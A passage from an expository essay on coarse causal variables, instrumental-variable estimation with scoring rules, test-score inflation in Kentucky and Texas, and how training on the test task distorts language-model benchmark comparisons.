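Pearl's reply works well for side effects, such as the harm from smoking, but less well for components. Body weight is the sum of fat, muscle, bone and water. When a man loses 6 kilograms of muscle, the muscle loss is how his weight fell, not a side effect of it. If fat and muscle affect mortality differently, no equation that contains only BMI is correct both for him and for a man who loses fat. If we add fat and muscle to the model, BMI := 28 no longer determines the result, just as setting total cholesterol to Medium didn't.

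Hernán and Taubman's demand is difficult to meet too, because no description of an intervention is complete. An hour of exercise may be swimming or boxing. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that even a standard cataract operation varies with the doctor, the equipment and the time of day. Such differences are harmless if they don't affect the outcome, and researchers in established fields mostly agree on which ones matter. Newer fields lack that agreement. For example, developers can train a language model to be more honest using human feedback or a written set of principles, and Jørgensen and colleagues see no shared intuition that settles whether these are two versions of one intervention.

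### What an instrument measures

Researchers who can't run a trial often look for an instrument. This is a variable that changes the treatment, is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. They call the last condition the exclusion restriction. Tsao and colleagues list several well-known studies that use instruments for coarse treatments. One used gene variants to estimate the effect of BMI on heart disease. Another used the quarter of the year in which people were born to estimate the effect of schooling on wages. (American pupils born early in the year reach the age at which they may leave school after slightly less schooling.)

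Suppose that raising the instrument by one unit changes component j by δⱼ. With the usual weights and effects, the coarse treatment changes by α₁δ₁ + … + αₖδₖ and the outcome by β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ. The standard estimate divides the change in the outcome by the change in the treatment:

(β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ)/(α₁δ₁ + … + αₖδₖ).

The method is attractive because hidden common causes are unrelated to the instrument and so drop out of the estimate. But the δs remain, so the estimate depends on which components the instrument changes.

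In the schooling study, the quarter of birth mainly affects how long potential dropouts stay in high school. If an employer rewards years of schooling, applicants may take evening courses instead. The study's estimate applies to those courses if each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total, which is the condition derived earlier for a total to have a single effect. Tsao and colleagues call this condition proportional aggregation and note that, for schooling, it would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as extra time in high school.

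Without proportional aggregation, the estimate is generally right only for interventions that change the components in the same proportions as the instrument does. Tsao and colleagues call these instrument-tuned interventions and consider them highly contrived, because a policymaker would need great luck or detailed knowledge of the components to carry one out.

In one of their simulations, the instrument raises two components equally. The intervention of interest raises the first component by 2 and lowers the second by 1 for each unit of the total. If the first component has no effect on the outcome and the second has an effect of 2, the intervention changes the outcome by −2 per unit. The estimate from the instrument instead approaches +1 as the sample grows.

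### Scoring rules as instruments

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, noticed that a scoring rule can itself be an instrument. In their example, a university admits students one at a time and predicts their college grades from their high-school grades and their score on the SAT, an admissions test. Family background affects both these features and college grades, so ordinary regression misestimates the features' effects on college grades. But the university can randomly vary the weights in its rule from one applicant to the next. The weights then affect how much effort applicants put into each feature but are unrelated to their backgrounds.

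The university estimates how the features and college grades each respond to the weights, then uses both estimates to calculate the effect of each feature on college grades. Miller and colleagues had shown that finding good incentives is at least as hard as finding causes. Harris and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their university runs an experiment instead of having to rely on existing records.

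They tried the method on simulated applicants based on the records of 1,000 real students. In the simulation, background affected both features and college grades, and SAT scores had no effect on college grades. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that a 100-point rise in SAT score increased college grades by about .05 of a grade point. Across 5,000 applicants, the instrumental estimate converged to the correct value of zero.

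The method assumes that each feature has a single effect. Applicants in the model can put effort into several activities, such as studying or taking a preparation course, but their effort affects college grades only through the recorded features. Which activity raised a feature therefore makes no difference to grades. This is treatment variation irrelevance again, and a coarse feature may not satisfy it.

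### What the experiment measures when the feature is coarse

For a coarse feature, the formula of Tsao and colleagues and the experiment of Harris and colleagues can be combined, though neither paper does so. Suppose the company that counts open-source contributions varies w, the reward per contribution, at random across applicants. In the earlier model of costs, the best response changes component j by wαⱼ/cⱼ, so δⱼ = αⱼ/cⱼ. With the earlier effects of 2 and −1 and costs of 4 and 1, one unit of reward produces .25 patches and 1 trivial edit, and the estimate is

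(2 × .25 − 1 × 1)/(.25 + 1) = −.5/1.25 = −.4.

This matches the figure calculated earlier from the costs, but the company no longer needs to know those costs. The company is deciding whether to reward contributions, so it needs the change in skill per contribution when it does, which is −.4, even though this isn't the only effect a contribution can have on skill. The instrument and the policy are the same reward, so they change the components in the same proportions. An instrument-tuned intervention would be contrived if the instrument were someone's date of birth and the policy were a training scheme.

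An ordinary regression on the company's past records can give an estimate with the opposite sign even without hidden common causes, because it reflects the old mix of patches and edits. If the numbers of patches and edits used to vary independently and by the same amount, the estimate is (2 − 1)/2 = +.5 points of skill per contribution.

To decide whether to offer the reward, the company doesn't need the ratio, only the fact that skill falls by .5 for each unit of reward. When a rule has several features, Harris and colleagues estimate this response for each weight and use the estimates to find the rule that improves outcomes most. In *Strategic instrumental variable regression*, a shorter account for general readers, Harris (2021) adds that the best rule need not weight features by their true effects. This way of finding the best rule uses only how outcomes respond to the rule, so it still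 works when features are coarse, as long as people's responses stay linear.

The same reasoning applies when people can change something that nobody measures. Harris and colleagues say that the rule is not a valid instrument in the model of Shavit and colleagues, where customers who learn to ride a motorcycle also become more reckless drivers. If the insurer randomly varied its reward for a motorcycle licence, it would estimate an effect of −1 per licence. That estimate would be correct for the effect of the reward but not for the effect of the licence itself, which improves the outcome by 1 when driving style stays fixed.

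### Misreading the results, and other limits

The company could still misinterpret its experiment. Tsao and colleagues prove that, when all the noise is normally distributed with equal variance, two models fit data on a coarse treatment equally well. In one, the treatment's components have different effects. In the other, the treatment has a single effect and the instrument also affects the outcome directly, which violates the exclusion restriction.

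With the numbers above, each contribution in the second model raises skill by .5, and each unit of reward directly lowers it by 1.125. One unit of reward adds 1.25 contributions, so skill changes by 1.25 × .5 − 1.125 = −.5, exactly as in the model with patches and edits. The company might conclude that contributing is good for applicants but that rewards spoil their motivation, and its data on rewards, totals and skill could not rule this out. Some statistical methods correct for a direct effect of the instrument. Here a perfect correction would remove the −1.125 and leave the regression's misleading figure of +.5. Tsao and colleagues warn that such corrections don't apply to coarse treatments unless the researcher can justify a particular realisation distribution. The company would do better to count patches and edits separately.

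The estimate also holds only for the ways people could respond during the experiment. If a tool like the one described earlier cut the cost of trivial edits to .25, the effect per contribution would fall from −.4 to (.5 − 4)/4.25, or about −.82. If costs are proportional, people change only one component, and their response to a small reward may be a poor guide to their response to a large one.

The effort a contribution takes also varies between people. Suppose that patches take 4 units of effort for half of the applicants and 1 for the rest, while edits take 1 for everyone. Each unit of reward lowers the skill of the first group by .5 and raises the skill of the second by 1. The experiment would then show an average skill gain of .25/1.625, or about .15, per contribution. The company would correctly conclude that the reward incentivises improvement on average, even though it makes half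 of the applicants less skilled.

The effect of an offer made to a few applicants may not predict its effect when everyone receives it. Thousands of people looking for faults to fix would soon use up the simple ones, making patches harder to produce. The consistency assumption is also supposed to exclude this, since it requires that one person's treatment not affect another's outcome.

Harris and colleagues' method assumes that effects are linear, that costs are quadratic, and that people know the rule and respond to it rationally. They advise checking these assumptions each time the method is used. They also accept that some people may find random rules unfair. The university can keep the variations small, but it then needs more applicants. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the variance of the weights and to the square root of the number of applicants, so halving the variance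 requires four times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

A second instrument can show that a feature has several effects. Suppose the company offers some randomly chosen applicants help with the paperwork for submitting patches. They write more patches but no more edits, and the help teaches them nothing about engineering. This instrument gives an estimate of +2 per contribution, compared with −.4 when the reward is the instrument. Under proportional aggregation, the two estimates would agree.

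Statisticians use the Sargan test to check whether estimates from different instruments differ by more than chance. Tsao and colleagues simulated it with samples of 1,000. It worked well when both instruments had a strong effect on the treatment, but had practically no power when both were weak. They recommend strong instruments and a lenient threshold for rejecting agreement. Even then, passing the test doesn't establish that the treatment has a single effect, because two instruments that change its components in the same proportions give the same estimate whatever effect each component has. For example, rewards in cash and in gift vouchers would probably both give an estimate of −.4.

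### When no result can count against the model

Suppose the company had trusted the regression, believed that each contribution raises skill by .5, and offered the reward. Contributions would have risen and skill would have fallen. The designer could conclude that her model was wrong. She could also say that the applicants gamed the rule. She might argue that correcting spelling isn't really contributing, so the experiment didn't test the effect of contributing.

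Jørgensen and colleagues use an invented dialogue to show where this kind of reply can lead. Omar has data on two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to change only B. When he finally sets B to 5 without changing A, she says her prediction has come true.

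If B caused A, setting B to 5 would have changed A, which is what Omar saw on the earlier attempt. Sofia refused to count that attempt, which excluded the only kind of result that could have shown she was wrong.

Her standard resembles the textbook definition of an intervention. An action counts as do(B = 5) if it sets B to 5, leaves every other variable's relation to its causes unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people take those relations from the model they are testing, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every experiment, so "A causes B" and "B causes A" both pass if both fit that data.

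Abandoning the definition is not enough to avoid the problem, because the same standard follows from the four requirements mentioned earlier, each of which looks harmless by itself:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
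- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph doesn't allow counts as no intervention at all.

Suppose an action counts as do(X = x). By the last requirement, its results are compatible with the graph, so the model contains some intervention that predicts them exactly, perhaps a complicated one that changes several variables at once. The action must also count as that intervention, and considering that intervention doesn't stop the action from counting as do(X = x). One action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so an action counts as do(X = x) only if do(X = x) predicts its results correctly. In the company's case, the complicated intervention is "applicants raised their count and also did something that lowered their skill", and the designer can always say that this happened.

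Experiments can count against a model only if one drops a requirement on what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues consider requiring only that an intervention cut a variable off from its usual causes. The diet that raises LDL in their cholesterol example then counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and its result refutes the coarse model.

They also consider counting an action as an intervention on a variable whenever it sets that variable as described, even if it changes others. This standard also rules out the reverse model, in which heart disease affects cholesterol. A diet that raises LDL by half a unit raises the heart disease score by 1 and total cholesterol by ½, but the reverse model predicts that total cholesterol will rise by only 1/6. So neither direction of the arrow gives a valid model of these two variables. Both standards are strict, and may rule out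 models that are sensible for most purposes if people can take many different actions.

The remaining proposal, discussed earlier, is to count only the simplest action that produces a change. Jørgensen and colleagues insist that the measure of simplicity come from outside the model, and effort meets that requirement. But if effort is the measure, the responses that test the model are the ones that take the least effort, which are also the ones the designer wanted to dismiss.

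The word "gaming" makes the dismissal easy because its definition includes the outcome. "Contributing builds skill unless applicants game the rule" therefore means only that contributing builds skill in the cases where it builds skill. The same statement would be true of buying books that nobody reads, which builds no skill.

The designer may still be right that trivial edits did the damage. Her claim becomes testable if she says in advance which responses don't count, and describes them by what applicants do rather than by what happens to their skill. For example, she could claim that patches build skill. The company can test this by counting patches separately, varying the reward for them at random and measuring skill afterwards. If skill rises, she was right about patches, although her original claim about contributions was false.

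If some applicants copy their patches and learn nothing, she has to choose again what counts as a patch. Jørgensen and colleagues think that causal abstraction in general faces this regress, because it explains interventions on coarse variables by interventions on finer ones and leaves open which real actions count as the finer interventions. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where a programmer can directly set the activity of a single unit. A company can't set an applicant's patches that way, so it has to find out how people write them.

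## Test scores as a coarse variable: learning, reallocation and coaching

Education researchers have long had to find out how people raise test scores. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, who helped to develop standardised achievement tests, warned that widespread use of a test would weaken the link between its scores and learning, because teachers would teach whatever the test measured. Low scores had few consequences for schools then, but American states later began to reward and punish schools according to their pupils' scores. Scores rose, and researchers wanted to know how much of the rise came from learning.

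### Elements and weights

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a way to separate meaningful gains from inflated ones. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing at Harvard, explains it more fully in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015). A test score combines many performance elements, which include everything that affects how well pupils do, such as understanding slope or being used to multiple-choice questions. An element's test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes.

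People who use the scores, such as parents and employers, want to know about something broader than the test, such as a pupil's grasp of mathematics. Koretz calls this the target of inference. It is also a combination of elements, and its inference weights express how much each element matters to the user. If A₁, …, Aₖ are a pupil's performance on the elements, a simple version is

score = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ,

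outcome = β₁A₁ + … + βₖAₖ,

where the αs are the test weights and the βs are the user's weights. The score is therefore a coarse variable like the count of contributions. In that example, however, the βs were causal effects, about which people can be mistaken. Here they express what a user cares about, so two users can have different βs without either being wrong.

The two sets of weights differ partly because tests are short. New York's eighth-grade curriculum once included one standard on the angles formed by intersecting lines and another on representing numerical information arithmetically, algebraically and graphically, without ranking either above the other. In its first four years, the state's test covered the first standard six times and the second not at all. Other elements, such as the format of the questions, affect the score but don't matter to the user.

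### Ways to raise a score

Supporters of accountability hope teachers will spend more time teaching, work harder and find better methods. Up to a point, all of these should produce real learning. At the other extreme, teachers can cheat, which raises scores without teaching students anything. Koretz is mainly interested in reallocation and coaching, which fall between these extremes.

Reallocation means shifting time and effort towards the content the test emphasises. If a school moves hours from history to mathematics, its mathematics scores still reflect how much mathematics the pupils know. Reallocation within mathematics can make the scores misleading, because pupils get better at the tested topics while falling behind on the rest.

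Coaching means preparing pupils for incidental features of the test. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorising the most common whole-number sides of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, which lets pupils answer some questions without understanding the Pythagorean theorem. New York's seventh-grade test had five questions in four years on comparing numbers in scientific notation. Four of the five listed four numbers written with powers of ten and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the biggest exponent, breaking ties by the larger number in front, and pupils could follow this advice without knowing what an exponent is.

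A predictable test is easy to coach for. Tests are predictable because adapting old questions costs less than writing new ones, similar questions make comparisons between years more precise, and teachers and parents protest when a test surprises them.

Reporting a separate score for each topic would expose reallocation if the test included the neglected topics, but it wouldn't expose coaching. A pupil who has memorised the triangles gets a higher score for the Pythagorean theorem, so that topic's score is as ambiguous as the total.

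Coaching can even make a score more accurate. If an unfamiliar test format makes pupils score lower than their knowledge warrants, practising the format removes the error. The pupils have learned nothing about the subject, so the higher score fits the definition of gaming, but someone using the scores would have no reason to object.

### Reallocation with two topics

An invented example shows how the verdict on reallocation depends on the user. Suppose a test gives 90% of its marks for angles and 10% for graphs, and an hour of teaching raises a class's mastery of either topic by 2 points. The teacher moves five hours from graphs to angles. Mastery of angles ends up 10 points higher than it would have been, and mastery of graphs 10 points lower. The score rises by

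.9 × 10 − .1 × 10 = 8 points.

| User's weight on angles | User's weight on graphs | Change in the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .1 | +8 | improvement |
| .7 | .3 | +4 | improvement |
| .5 | .5 | 0 | gaming |
| .3 | .7 | −4 | gaming |

If a user has the same weights as the test, the two sums are identical, so no reallocation that raises the score can be gaming for this user. The user in the second row also sees an improvement, but only half as large as the increase in the score.

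The verdict here changes at a weight of .5 because one topic gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose the class already knew most of the material on angles, so the extra hours add only 6 points. The score still rises, by .9 × 6 − .1 × 10 = 4.4, but the outcome now improves only for users whose weight on angles is above 10/16, or .625. A user with a weight of .6, who gained 2 points in the original case, now loses .4.

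Aligning tests with a state's official standards for what pupils should learn doesn't solve the problem for the many users of test scores who don't accept those standards as the target. Education Week (2008) described a dispute in which a critic named Carey argued that when pupils do well on a state test and badly on a national one, the two tests simply follow different standards. This is a fair reply for anyone who accepts the state's standards. But Koretz imagines an employer near Washington who hires people educated in Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, at a time when the three had different standards, and who would expect the same mathematics from all its employees.

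Standards also leave many weights unspecified, as the New York example shows, and alignment does nothing to prevent coaching. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (2005), Koretz concluded that policymakers can't rely on alignment alone.

### Kentucky in the 1990s

To check whether a gain is real, researchers usually compare scores on the test that schools are under pressure to improve with scores on an audit test, which covers similar material but has few or no consequences for the school. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both. Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues were the first to make this comparison, in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), which randomly assigned whole groups of pupils to tests. It found that four years after a district changed its testing programme, third-grade mathematics scores were too high by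 half a school year. Teachers in the district felt strong pressure to raise scores, though they faced no formal penalties.

Later studies usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. A sample of pupils in each state takes this federal test. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so the test as a whole can cover much more than a normal exam.

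Kentucky introduced a test with rewards and penalties for schools in the early 1990s. For most questions, pupils had to write out answers or carry out tasks. The legislature required the test to reflect the NAEP frameworks, which made NAEP an unusually suitable audit test. Koretz reports that after two years fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Koretz and Sheila Barron, found that over three years fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics scores rose about four times as much on the state test as on NAEP.

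Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers had made broad changes to their teaching as well as preparing pupils for the test. But the teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Unlike the comparison of scores, this is direct evidence about realisations, because the teachers had seen how the gains came about. It does, however, rely on their impressions.

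Kentucky's fourth-graders did eventually improve on NAEP, with reading scores rising between 1994 and 1998. But some people suspected that the state had left more pupils with disabilities out of the national test, which can raise the average without any pupil reading better. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher examined how pupils similar to the excluded ones had done on the state's reading test and concluded that the NAEP gain was as large as first reported. So the early gains on the state test were a poor guide to reading, but it would be wrong to conclude that Kentucky's pupils learned nothing during the decade.

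### Texas and the later national comparison

Texas reported such large gains in test scores in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compares fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. On the state test, scores rose by .31 to .49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by .13 for white pupils and .15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the country as a whole. The gap between white and black pupils grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, to about half the size of the NAEP gap.

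Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state's mathematics test tended to do well on an independent mathematics test, with a correlation of .46. But the schools' average scores on the same two tests had a correlation of only .02, while their averages on the independent tests correlated with each other at .71 or more, even across subjects. One explanation is that schools differed greatly in how much they prepared pupils for the state test. Preparation that everyone in a school receives would change the order of the schools but leave the order of pupils within each school much the same. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because the 20 schools were not a representative sample.

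*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the most recent study of this kind, suggests that such large discrepancies are unusual. It made 628 comparisons of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, each for one state, grade and subject, leaving out the pandemic years. On average, state scores rose by about .05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. The gap varied over time, and between 2011 and 2013 there was none.

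The correlation between the changes on the two tests, corrected for sampling error, was only .47, or .61 for the years since 2015. The true figures may be higher, because putting a state's tests from different years on the same scale introduces an error that nobody has measured well. Under the largest error the study considered, the correlation since 2015 would be .87.

Their model also shows how much to discount a gain on a state test. In the data since 2015, if one state's scores rose by .1 standard deviations more than the average state's, the best prediction is that its NAEP scores rose by only about .02 more than average. This discount reflects how schools raised scores during those years, so a new incentive or method of preparation could make it wrong.

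### What a gap between two tests can show

Suppose the weights in each test add up to one. If every element improved by the same amount, both tests would show the same gain. So if the gains differ by more than chance would explain, some elements improved more than others.

Comparing scores on the state test and an audit test doesn't show which elements improved. In the earlier example, state test scores rose by 8 points when the teacher moved five hours from graphs to angles. Scores on an audit test that gave both topics equal weight would not have risen at all. But the same two results would appear if the teacher had coached pupils in tricks that work only on the state's questions and are worth 8 points, or had changed enough of their answers to add 8 points. For a user who puts a weight of .7 on angles, reallocation improves the outcome by 4 points, while coaching and cheating don't improve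 it. This user can't tell from the two scores whether the outcome improved by 4 points or not at all.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Koretz attributes much of the inflation to reallocation and coaching, while a critic in the Nonpartisan Education Review argues that coaching has only modest effects and that poor test security explains the larger cases. A gap between two tests can also arise without anyone responding to either test, for example when one is a closer match to what schools were already teaching. Reardon and colleagues found their average gap consistent with both inflation and a sensible focus on the state's curriculum, and they treat it as a description, not as evidence for either explanation.

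A gap also does not show that the audit test is right. Klein and colleagues quote Linn's warning about this, and NAEP's weights are only one possible set. A gap is stronger evidence of gaming when both tests are meant to measure the same thing, as in Kentucky, and when the gap is very large.

The absence of a gap between the two tests also doesn't rule out coaching. If both use multiple-choice questions, practice at eliminating wrong answers will raise both scores. Similarly, two instruments that change a treatment's components in the same proportions will agree even if those components have different effects.

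More detailed data can narrow the possibilities. Koretz cites a study by Jennings and Bearak in which pupils gained more on questions about content that had been weighted heavily in previous years, as one would expect if teachers study old tests. Researchers can also ask teachers what they do. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' responses to high-stakes testing and the validity of gains*, tried several kinds of survey question and found that the most promising kind shows teachers actual items from the test they are preparing for and from other tests.

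### AI benchmark scores

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a fixed method of marking. A model can score higher because it has become more capable in general, or because its training prepared it for that benchmark.

Having a benchmark's questions in the training data is the equivalent of cheating, though it can happen by accident. Developers check for this. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing all 1,535 tasks in a training set with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using searches for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find copied or paraphrased questions, but it isn't designed to find training on new questions of the same general kind, which is closer to reallocation or coaching.

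In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first released in 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. Developers may add question-and-answer examples to the text a model first learns from, or choose that text by how much it improves benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as misconduct, but they show that it can distort comparisons.

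They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the point below which models do no better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

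They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. In another experiment, they compared older models with and without the extra training. Those with it led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original lead.

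The multiple-choice format seems to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the possible answers and looked at which answer a model rated most probable, the lead almost vanished. Two other benchmarks normally use this method, and the newer models had no significant lead on them until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which raised the lead to 11 or 12 points. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more. In Koretz's terms, they had improved on an element with a high test weight and, for someone interested in knowledge, an inference weight of zero.

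Low scores were also ambiguous. The Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little test material, did no better than guessing on MMLU at any size. After the same extra training as the others, they did about as well as two better-known families that had used similar amounts of computation. Here coaching made the scores more accurate, because the unfamiliar format had hidden what the models could do.

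The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because practice on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics, as it would a pupil. The experiment shows that older models could catch up when given the same practice, but not that the practice was useless to someone who wants mathematics problems solved. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

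Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy more widely. To find out whether different benchmarks would rank models in the same order, they trained each of 61 models separately on the practice data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark. Without this training, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average. With it, the figure was about 88% (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from .52 to .76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

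After equal preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the models' scores. Zhang and colleagues call this factor model potential, and suggest that much of the remaining disagreement in ordinary scores comes from differences in how well training had prepared each model for particular tests. Their method makes preparation roughly equal so that differences in scores reflect potential. Schools couldn't easily do the same, because coaching every pupil equally would take time away from teaching. A researcher can train a copy of a model and leave the original unchanged. However, most of the benchmarks were multiple choice and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so potential for longer and more varied work might not reduce to one factor.

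Outcomes other than potential also matter. Suppose a developer adds multiple-choice practice to a model's training, and the model's MMLU score rises by 7 points. A company that will train the model further gains little, because it could have supplied the practice itself, but a company that needs the model to answer multiple-choice questions without further training gains the full 7 points. The rise is therefore gaming if the outcome is potential, and improvement if the outcome is how well the model performs as it stands.

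## Choosing the variables and the level of detail

A school system chooses variables when it decides whether to report one mathematics score or a score for each topic. A company does the same when it decides whether to count all contributions together or count patches separately from trivial edits. Such choices reversed the verdicts in the earlier examples, so a designer needs a way to choose variables well.

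### Criteria for a good variable

James Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, gives one test for when a few coarse variables can replace many fine ones. Researchers fix the coarse variables by intervention and consider every change to the fine variables that leaves the coarse ones the same. If none of these changes alters the effect, the fine variables are conditionally irrelevant to it and researchers can leave them out. Total cholesterol fails this test in the first version of Spirtes and Scheines's example and passes it in the second, where only the total matters.

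Woodward also recommends variables that one can set independently. An applicant can combine any number of patches with any number of trivial edits, but nobody can have five patches and a total of three contributions. This is a reason to record patches and edits rather than patches and the total, unless applicants' time is so limited that making more edits means making fewer patches.

The two particles described by Spirtes suggest another test, which needs only data. Suppose their positions vary independently and by the same amount. C (twice the first position plus the second) and D (the first plus twice the second) then have a correlation of .8, although neither affects the other. Someone who had measured only C and D would look for an outside cause of both and never find one. In the slides *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt likewise warns that arbitrary choices of variables produce correlated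 noise terms. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that badly defined variables can also mislead the standard algorithms for finding causes. They propose detecting such variables by breaking the data into statistically independent components.

Independence can't always determine which variables to choose. If LDL and HDL are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent, so the data don't show which pair to use. Other distributions can be more informative. If separate fair coin flips determine whether each component is high or low, a sum at its maximum implies a difference of zero, so the sum and difference are related even though LDL and HDL are not. Even then, the data show only how the components varied before anyone rewarded them.

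Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, suggest checking whether a model still works in new settings. If it doesn't, they argue, either some of its variables don't cause the outcome or the variables have the wrong level of detail. Total cholesterol would fail this check in the two countries compared earlier, where 61% and 29% of people with a Medium total had heart disease. An insurer with data from both countries could discover that something was wrong with the total without running an experiment, but not if the countries had the same mix of HDL and LDL.

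These tests mostly favour finer variables, but Dong (2022) points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that coarse variables are often easier to measure, make models simpler and reveal patterns that cover many cases. Dong would give up a coarse variable only when its ambiguity exceeds a reasonable degree. For a verdict on gaming, the same-direction criterion makes this limit more definite by allowing ambiguity about the size of an effect but not about its direction.

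Philosophers disagree about whether such criteria can select the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's theory favours explanations that are either at too low a level or so general that they are virtually vacuous. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, answers recent critics by defending two further criteria, stability and proportionality. A relation is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change, and the description of a cause is proportional if it contains neither too much detail nor too little. Franklin-Hall's worry about vacuity also applies to scoring rules. "Whatever makes people better engineers" would be a feature with exactly the right effect on skill, but a company couldn't measure it without already knowing what makes people better engineers.

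### Grouping states by their effects

Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed a procedure, causal feature learning, that constructs coarse variables from data instead of relying on someone to propose them. It starts from a complete list of fine-grained states, such as the four combinations of HDL and LDL. Let man(i) be the manipulation that puts the system in state i. Two states, i₁ and i₂, belong to the same group if

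P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every outcome j.

The resulting groups form the causal partition. The coarse variable C records which group a state belongs to, and do(C = c) means putting the system in any state in group c. All the states in a group have the same effect, so nobody has to supply a realisation distribution. According to *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, the causal partition is the coarsest one that keeps all the causal information.

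The table applies this rule to Spirtes and Scheines's probabilities for each illness separately.

| HDL | LDL | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | .4 | .1 | .2 | .3 |
| high | low | .1 | .3 | .9 | .3 |
| low | high | .8 | .3 | .2 | .8 |
| high | high | .3 | .8 | .9 | .8 |
| **Groups in the causal partition** | | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

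In the first version, all four risks of heart disease differ, so the rule keeps all four states separate. Total cholesterol merges the two middle rows, so it is what Eberhardt calls over-aggregated. In the second version, the two middle rows have the same risk, so the rule merges them and constructs total cholesterol. The rule constructs HDL for Disease 1 and LDL for Disease 2. The right way to divide cholesterol therefore depends on the outcome, and an insurer that wants to predict all three illnesses has to keep all four states.

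*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* tests the procedure on a simulation of 100 neurons responding to images. A horizontal bar makes some of the neurons fire together in a pulse 80% of the time, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm 80% of the time. The other neurons don't respond to the images but produce a rhythm of their own half the time. From 10,000 images and responses, the procedure correctly distinguished images with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and it left the irrelevant rhythm out of its classification. An algorithm that grouped the responses by how similar they looked would have split every true group in two, because the rhythm is conspicuous. A company that wants to classify contributions should likewise group them by their effect on skill rather than by appearance.

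Effects estimated from real data, however, are never exactly equal, so in practice the algorithm merges states with similar effects. Someone has to decide how similar the effects must be.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Finding the causal partition directly would take an experiment on every state, which is impractical when the states are all possible images or all possible kinds of contribution. The Causal Coarsening Theorem allows existing records to reduce the number of experiments needed.

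Records alone give an observational partition, which groups states with the same P(j | i), the probability of each outcome among cases already in that state. A hidden common cause can make this partition differ from the causal one. The theorem states that the causal partition is nevertheless almost always a coarsening of the observational partition, meaning that one can obtain it by merging observational groups without splitting any. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have probability zero if one draws the probabilities from a continuous range. A researcher can therefore proceed in three steps:

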